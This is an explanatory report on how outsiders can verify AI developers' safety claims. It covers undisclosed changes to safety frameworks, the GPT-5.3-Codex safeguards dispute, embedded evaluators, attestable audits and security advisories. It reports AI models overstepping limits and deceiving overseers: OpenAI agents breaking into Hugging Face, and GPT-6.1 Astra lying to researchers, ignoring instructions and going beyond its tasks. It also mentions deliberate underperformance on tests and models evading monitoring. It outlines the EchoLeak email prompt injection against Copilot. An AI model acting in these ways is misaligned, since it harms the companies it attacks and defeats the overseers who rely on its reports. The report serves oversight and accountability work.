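OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework between the beta version of December 2023 and version 2 of April 2025. Zhu classed 18 as announced, 14 as partially announced and 10 as silent. The strict rate of undisclosed changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 24 of 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent ones, is 10 of 42, or 24%.

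One change listed in OpenAI's changelog lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. Critics could find this change immediately because it was listed. OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside testing, but didn't include that among the changelog's 12 items. In the beta version of the framework, it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its releases. In version 2, only an optional clause on outside evaluation remains. OpenAI still gave the US and British government institutes early access to GPT-5.3-Codex after this change.

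Developers published an account of what changed for eight of the 12 revisions that Zhu traced. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not fully identify 252 of them (64%), including 118 (30% of the total) that they did not identify at all. The share not fully identified ranged from 48% for DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Its 88 material changes, including the loss of the MASK limit, therefore count toward neither percentage. This is a weakness of the measure, because a developer that explains nothing has no rate and may look better in a ranking than one that wrote an incomplete changelog.

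Across all 12 revisions, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) loosened them, by weakening them, removing them or moving them to another document. Developers failed to fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient measure the rates were similar (33% and 30%), so developers left out the two kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the loosened commitments they did mention. Microsoft, for example, described halving the required frequency of its discussions as "adjusting the update cadence".

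The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so it does not mean that the frameworks became weaker overall. With the new commitments included, weakened commitments make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and gives a dropped promise to delete a model's weights the same value as a change to a meeting schedule.

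### How far to trust the study

The main limitation is that no human other than Zhu coded the documents. Claude models did the first pass and three repeat runs, and later recoded the disputed rows without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Zhu wrote the coding rules, expected a particular result and settled the disagreements. Agreement between the models shows that they can apply the rules consistently, but not that an independent person would accept Zhu's readings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study.

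The coders agreed well on which changes were material but much less on which were announced. On the announcement question, the two models that coded the sample scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced.

The strict rate of 64% is more robust than the lenient rate of 30%. Before Zhu rechecked the disputed rows, the rates were 67% and 53%. Both rates fell, to 49% and 20%, when Zhu counted changed sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

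Zhu had no comparable figures for other regulated documents, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high. The study also does not show that anyone hid a change on purpose. An employee who writes a changelog after months of work on a new policy will naturally describe its main themes and forget smaller edits.

Zhu has published the documents, the coding and the scripts, so readers can check and dispute any row. The before-and-after texts are the most reliable part of the study because readers can compare them without relying on its percentages.

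### Anthropic's voluntary and legal frameworks

Anthropic's voluntary framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has published redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, for five of the policy's eight revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, and found five material changes. The redline showed all five, while Anthropic's written summaries fully identified only three. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter, but they can do so without relying on the company's summary.

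Anthropic did not publish a redline for the largest revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, though it explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision and found that Anthropic's account failed to fully identify 58 of them. For example, the account did not mention that Anthropic had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Both versions are still public, so readers can compare them by hand.

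Readers could not do the same with Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the document on model risks on its trust portal. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice require companies to publish or file such frameworks and their updates. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go further than the law requires. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division in May, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same two sets of rules. Anthropic's portal therefore includes its main document about model behavior because the law required Anthropic to publish it somewhere, and probably not because customers' security reviewers asked for it.

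By July 24, 2026, the compliance framework was in its fourth version. Its changelog covered every version since December 2025, but Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer available on the portal. According to the March entry, Anthropic revised the tiers in all four risk categories to match its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". In June it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Neither entry indicates whether a model now has to be more or less dangerous to cross a threshold, and a reader who had not saved the old versions could not find out from the portal.

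When Anthropic announced the framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". There is no evidence that Anthropic has abandoned any commitment in the framework. Trust portals are meant to give customers the current version of each file, so Anthropic may have routinely removed the old ones. Still, it is odd that outsiders can check changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy more easily than changes to the framework it wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic could fix this by putting three old files back on the portal.

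### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Even when a framework doesn't change, people can disagree about what it requires. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore possibly SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

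The dispute concerned one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" as a requirement for large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity capability. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them. The entry has no further condition. In the neighboring column on risks, however, OpenAI warns about High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A model with both could get around the company's monitoring.

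The Midas Project read the table literally and concluded that OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but did not appear to have them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the model's system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, so on this reading OpenAI did not need the safeguards. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me."

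Outsiders could establish a lot from the public documents. The Midas Project had the better case on the wording, because OpenAI put the condition about autonomy in the description of the danger and not in the list of duties. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 revision, also took High cybersecurity capability to trigger misalignment safeguards, though it added "probably". OpenAI's version makes sense as a policy, since the danger it describes requires both capabilities. But OpenAI published the clarification along with the model that needed it, and should have resolved the ambiguity sooner.

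The public also knows that OpenAI did not have adequate safeguards, if the framework required them. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it reviewed the model's internal use only after the fact, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. Outsiders could not have known this without OpenAI's disclosure.

Outsiders could not establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The system card contains evidence on both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours, but Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. An appointed assessor with full access would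 have had the same difficulty, because nobody had defined the score at which a model counts as autonomous.

### After the dispute

The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation in February. The dispute revived in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned no official decision on the earlier complaint. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the model behind the break-in "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, but it makes OpenAI's February defense much harder to use for later models.

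In February OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. Zhu's collection, assembled around September, contains no version newer than the 2025 one.

Several experts also told Nolan that the models in the July incident seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for doubt, because one way to reach Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models had reached that level.

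OpenAI did slow down the following month. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

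On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. The pause was probably a real sacrifice, but outsiders cannot tell whether it satisfied the framework. OpenAI promised to halt only until it had specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides when it has done so. Some work on Astra also continued during August, under stricter security.

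### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

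This is good evidence that a developer's internal standards can stop a release. OpenAI was preparing to go public and gave up a model it had expected to be better than the one it was selling. Safety may not have been the only reason, since customers would not want a model that ignores instructions either. But a company that did not take its standards seriously could have released the model with a warning.

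It is weaker evidence that the published framework works. The framework's capability thresholds cover what a model can do, while the reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra concerned how it behaved. The bar may have come from the stricter requirements for evidence of alignment that OpenAI announced in August and described as going beyond the current framework. OpenAI's phrase about the bar does not identify a test or a limit, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would also have failed.

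The public learned of the decision largely through newspapers. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) notes that The New York Times reported it, in addition to the Journal. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model they hold back may leave no public record. Other companies may have shelved models without the public knowing, so outsiders cannot credit the companies that do this or identify those that never do.

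A one-page notice could solve much of this problem. If OpenAI had published the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, along with the test's limit and the model's result, readers could have looked for the same test in the GPT-6.2 Astra system card seven weeks later and seen whether the new model passed.

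## Outside assessors and technical proofs

Some evidence about a model has to stay confidential, such as customers' data, methods an attacker could copy, and training details a competitor would like to have. A company can still let others verify claims based on this evidence. The company can show the material to an outside assessor, who publishes conclusions. It can also run a test on special hardware that signs the result, so outsiders can trust the result without seeing the model or the test questions.

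### What "externally tested" can mean

Suppose the maker of Heron, the imaginary chatbot, announces that outsiders tested Heron 3.2 before its release. They might have spent two days typing questions into the finished product, under a contract that let the company block their report. Or they might have spent three months in the company's offices, reading training records and choosing their own tests. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know:

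1. What could the assessors see?
2. How long did they have, and at what stage of the model's development?
3. Who chose the tests?
4. Who paid?
5. Who decided what to publish?
6. What could the company black out?

Access limits what an assessor can discover. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. In realistic scenarios, the probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is promising for detecting hidden objectives, but an assessor who can only send messages to a product can't use a probe.

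The stage at which outsiders test a model matters because the model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because its causes arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to work inside AI companies.

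Readers often can't answer the six questions. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant deeper access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' work.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On October 15 the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work on those terms.

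The six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners inside the largest banks.

METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

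On November 5 METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data.

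METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

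METR also describes a broader right to redact than the October announcement does, covering "any non-public information" in the post. The work began in August, before the announcement, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference. Later reports will show whether redactions stay within the announcement's narrower categories.

### What access revealed

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR had. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

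The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, and a reader with only the public version could not have known about the omission. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have raised that objection from the published text.

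Deep access was also useful at OpenAI. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's pledge in September by promising "employee level" access to outside evaluators. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

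- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would give it away.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It sets its own priorities within that run. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
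- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
- Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the work "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

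Transluce has published the terms of its access to OpenAI's models in unusual detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

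The most serious restriction is that Transluce may study an unreleased model but cannot publish results about it. This limits what the public can learn about the models that worry Apollo Research most. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some authority over the company will see them.

Apollo Research accepted a different restriction. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction could prevent Apollo from spreading an employee's honest mistake, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from employees who disagree with their managers.

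| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff for each assessment |
| Time | Pledged as ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce; four months for Apollo |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Agreed for each assessor; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Payment | None for the November assessment, apart from free tokens | None for Transluce, apart from computing costs |
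| Publication | No veto | Assessors publish; Transluce must omit unreleased models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, by the October terms; any non-public information in the November reports | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |

Under the announced terms, METR has much more freedom at Anthropic than any of the four has at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

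OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". It intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary, but concludes that it does not fulfill Altman's pledge. Both judgments seem right. A buyer who reads that OpenAI has "embedded assessors" should ask which of the four did the work and what they were allowed to publish.

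Each assessor has kept at least some right to explain the limits of its own work. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. It will also record its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every assessor did the same, the phrase "externally tested" would be much easier to interpret.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels do not rate the safety of the company or its models.

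| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
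| AAL-4 | Rule out any materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose Heron's maker gives an auditor doctored training records. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept them. An AAL-2 auditor might notice that the records contradict an interview or a monitoring log. Only an AAL-4 auditor could be confident that the company had not created a consistent set of false records.

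In February and March 2026, METR went beyond testing a single product and assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because its staff could compare a public report with the private one and question the people behind it. But the November assessment covered only one subject, and AAL-2 requires a more complete view of the company. OpenAI's four pilots vary widely but are probably between the first two levels. None of these arrangements is near AAL-3.

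Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the scale, and these organizations could gain work if companies aim for higher levels. But Brundage and colleagues are modest about their own field, rating its existing practice at the bottom of the scale.

### Objections to embedded assessors

Critics object mainly that the company can end the arrangement. A month before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The comparison with banking is weakest here, since a bank cannot dismiss a government examiner.

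The terms only partly address this. Anthropic could not end METR's access quietly, and doing so just after praising outside scrutiny would hurt its reputation somewhat. Transluce's right to disclose refused requests creates a similar reputational risk. But this deterrent is weakest when a company has the most to lose from an assessor's findings, so it may not protect access in a crisis.

There are also very few assessors. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its assessments of frontier risk. The equivalent of two and a half people could study one question at Anthropic, but could hardly inspect a whole company that changes its models every few weeks. A mistake in METR's methods could also affect its conclusions about several developers at once. Brundage and colleagues recommend a program to accredit auditors and a body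 to oversee them, though training enough people would take time.

Conflicts of interest are harder to judge. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors. Those standards may be too strict for a field in which most experts know one another, but stricter rules than the current ones would still help. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between an auditor and a developer. OpenAI's published protocols have headings for both.

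Payment is another source of conflicts of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. METR and Transluce avoid this problem by refusing fees, but they still depend on the companies for computing power and access. SOC 2 auditors are also paid by their clients, but they answer to a licensing board and apply established criteria.

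The best evidence of METR's independence is that it published its disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, when it could have pleased the company by leaving that out. But the disagreement was not a severe test of independence, because METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important question of whether the models posed a high risk of catastrophe.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra makes the more basic objection that the field cannot develop safety standards if it must rely on judgments it cannot inspect. Companies do not yet make standardized claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify, and nobody has settled methods for measuring the danger. An accountant can apply existing criteria to confidential records, but METR has to work out its criteria as it goes, and other researchers can't easily improve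 them if most of the evidence is blacked out.

Anthropic replies that some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are real, but they justify different periods of secrecy. Instructions for an attack should stay secret for as long as they work, while a figure for computing power may lose its commercial value within a year or two. Anthropic could commit to releasing the evidence it redacted for commercial reasons after a fixed delay. Other researchers could then check METR's judgment, though too late to influence decisions about the model.

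Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeating a confidential test usually means appointing another assessor, though technical proof could make that unnecessary for some claims.

### How an attestable audit works

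When a researcher runs a secret test on a secret model, everyone else normally has to trust the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into or alter. The chip encrypts the sealed part's memory and holds a secret key that it uses to sign statements about which software is running there.

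Take the claim that Heron 3.2, without its safeguards, gets fewer than 20% of the questions in a confidential biology test right. Heron's maker does not want to give anyone the model, and the test's owner does not want to give Heron's maker the questions. The audit would go as follows:

1. The sealed environment starts from a published software image, which anyone can inspect and rebuild. It creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a statement that links the public key to that image.
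2. Heron's maker and the test's owner each check the signature. If it is valid, they know that only the published software can decrypt what they send.
3. Heron's maker sends the encrypted model. The test's owner sends the encrypted questions and the code that runs and scores them.
4. The environment decrypts the files and computes a hash of each, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. If someone changed a single weight in the model, the fingerprint would be completely different.
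5. The environment runs the test and reduces the answers to one overall result, such as 17% correct.
6. The chip signs a statement that joins the three fingerprints (model, questions and code) to that result. The statement goes into a public log.

Anyone can then verify the signature. A reader still cannot see the model or the questions, but knows that a model with this fingerprint got this score on a test with that fingerprint. If Heron's maker gives an assessor access to its servers, the assessor can compute the fingerprint of the model there and compare it with the one in the log.

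The proof therefore lets the public confirm that the test produced 17%, provided that the hardware is sound. Without the proof, only an appointed assessor could confirm this part of the claim.

### What the signature leaves open

The signature does not show that the test is any good. If the 100 questions came from a school textbook, or if the scoring code counted correct answers as wrong, the chip would still sign the misleading result. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so readers have to trust their judgment. The method also cannot show whether a model lacked knowledge or deliberately underperformed.

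A signed score can also vary by chance. In one of the trial's tests, a compressed model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of prompts in the sealed environment, but to 2.0% and 1.7% on ordinary processors, largely because a model picks its words partly at random. A developer could exploit this by running a test several times and advertising the best result, so readers should check the log for other runs.

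Readers also have to trust the hardware's maker. In the trial, Amazon made the hardware and ran the cloud servers. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Repeating an audit on chips from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, since readers could choose which signature to believe. But it would also make leaks more likely, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the model or the questions.

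Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip by proving mathematically that a computation was correct, without revealing the secret inputs. But Schnabl and colleagues say current versions for AI models are orders of magnitude slower.

### What it cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Their sealed environment could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run AI models, so they ran the model on ordinary processors with limited memory. To make it fit, they compressed it by storing each weight in 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared the results with those from an uncompressed copy on a GPU.

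| | Sealed environment | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the prices Schnabl and colleagues list, the sealed environment cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. They put the overhead at 21.7 times, but by those same prices that is the figure for the ordinary processor. At these rates, a million-token test would take about six days and cost $58 in the sealed environment, compared with under an hour and a half and $1.20 on the GPU.

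The expense is minor for a small model, but six days is a long wait for a company about to release a product. Most of the overhead came from running without a GPU. Some newer GPUs have their own sealed environments. Schnabl and colleagues had not built a finished system on such chips, but they expect one to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. They also noted in 2025 that the sealed mode did not work across several GPUs, which would rule out the largest models.

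Another problem is that the compressed copy was 7.5 percentage points less accurate than the full model, so a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous could easily be true of the copy and false of the original. The system can prove that the copy came from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the copy as a valid approximation. But only a test of the full model would be convincing evidence that it is too weak to be dangerous.

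### Which model is answering?

An audit of one model does not show that customers get the same one. Heron's maker could audit a cautious version and then serve a cheaper or less careful one under the same name. Schnabl and colleagues address this by using a sealed environment for the customer-facing service as well as the audit.

When that environment starts, it fetches the signed audit from the public log. It then computes the fingerprint of the model it has received and shuts down if the fingerprint does not match the audit. A customer sends an encrypted question and receives an answer with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is dangerous, the customer can show the statement to a regulator as proof that the audited model produced it.

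This works only if the company serves its customers from sealed hardware, which at the trial's speed would be far too slow for a popular chatbot. Extra safety instructions can also change a model's answers without changing its weights, as they did for Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, so a matching fingerprint would not fully establish how the product behaves. The signed statement would have to cover the instructions and any filters as well.

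### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a large service on similar principles, although it uses them to prove claims about privacy. Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple promises that its servers use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterward, and that even Apple's staff cannot read it.

On an ordinary trust portal, only an assessor could check a promise like xAI's pledge to delete stored requests after 30 days. Apple instead publishes its server software for researchers to examine and records the fingerprint of each version in a public log, which it can add to but not secretly rewrite. A phone sends a request only after receiving proof that the server is running a version in the log, and it encrypts the request so that only such a server can read it.

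Researchers can run Apple's server software on their own Macs and look for ways it might store or leak a request. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. If Apple added code that saved users' questions, it would have to publish that code, or its own phones would not connect to the servers. Schnabl and colleagues cite Apple's system as a precedent for letting anyone rebuild and inspect the software that runs an audit.

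Users still have to trust Apple's chips and rely on researchers to inspect the software. The system also provides no evidence that the answers are accurate or harmless, because a dangerous model could run on it with the same privacy protections. But Apple's promise about deletion is now specific enough for outsiders to disprove if it is false, unlike most statements on trust portals.

AI developers could adopt one part of this cheaply, without special hardware. Heron's maker could publish a fingerprint of every model version on the day of its release. Customers could not check the fingerprint, since they don't have the weights. But an assessor or a court could later use it to check whether the model the company handed over was the one it had released, so the company could not secretly substitute a safer version after an accident.

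## How security advisories make vendors' claims checkable

In a security advisory, a vendor admits a specific fault in its own product, which vendors almost never do in their trust portals. They have good reason to publish the admission, because the person who found the flaw can often go public without them. Outsiders can therefore check advisories more easily than most evidence about model safety, though the system works less well for products that run on the vendor's own servers, as most AI products do.

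### EchoLeak, from discovery to advisory

Researchers and vendors usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and both publish afterward. Many finders set a deadline and publish when it passes, whether or not a fix is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Governments encourage the practice. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on disclosure programs, written with the National Security Agency and partners from Japan, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

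EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how this works for an AI product. Researchers at Aim Security, a startup, spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and found that an attacker could steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. The email looked innocent but contained hidden instructions, which Copilot read in the background and followed, pulling sensitive data out of internal files. The employee did not have to click anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

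Aim reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, but further problems emerged in May. Microsoft finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and published its advisory on June 11, the day Aim released its research.

Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side", partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of attack to them. In *Setting the standard for vulnerability response*, Microsoft had set a goal of halving the time between confirming a cloud flaw and fixing it. Under a 90-day rule, Aim could have published around the start of May, before the fix was complete. It chose to wait, which kept the method from attackers but left customers using a vulnerable assistant without knowing it.

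The table follows EchoLeak through each step and lists who outside Microsoft could have contradicted the company.

| Step | What happened | Who could contradict Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Aim built an attack that worked | Anyone who repeated the attack before the fix |
| Private notice | Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 | Aim, which knew what it had sent and when |
| Deadline | Aim waited for a full fix | Aim, by publishing early |
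| CVE identifier | Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 on April 9 | Aim, or the program that oversees the numbers |
| Affected versions | Microsoft entered only a dash | Almost nobody, since customers cannot see versions |
| Severity score | Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 | Anyone with the formula; a US agency scored it 7.5 |
| Fix | Microsoft changed its own servers | Any Copilot user who tried the published attack again |
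| Credit | Microsoft publicly thanked Aim | Aim, or another finder with an earlier report |
| Use by attackers | Microsoft said no customers were affected | A customer who found traces of an attack, or CISA |

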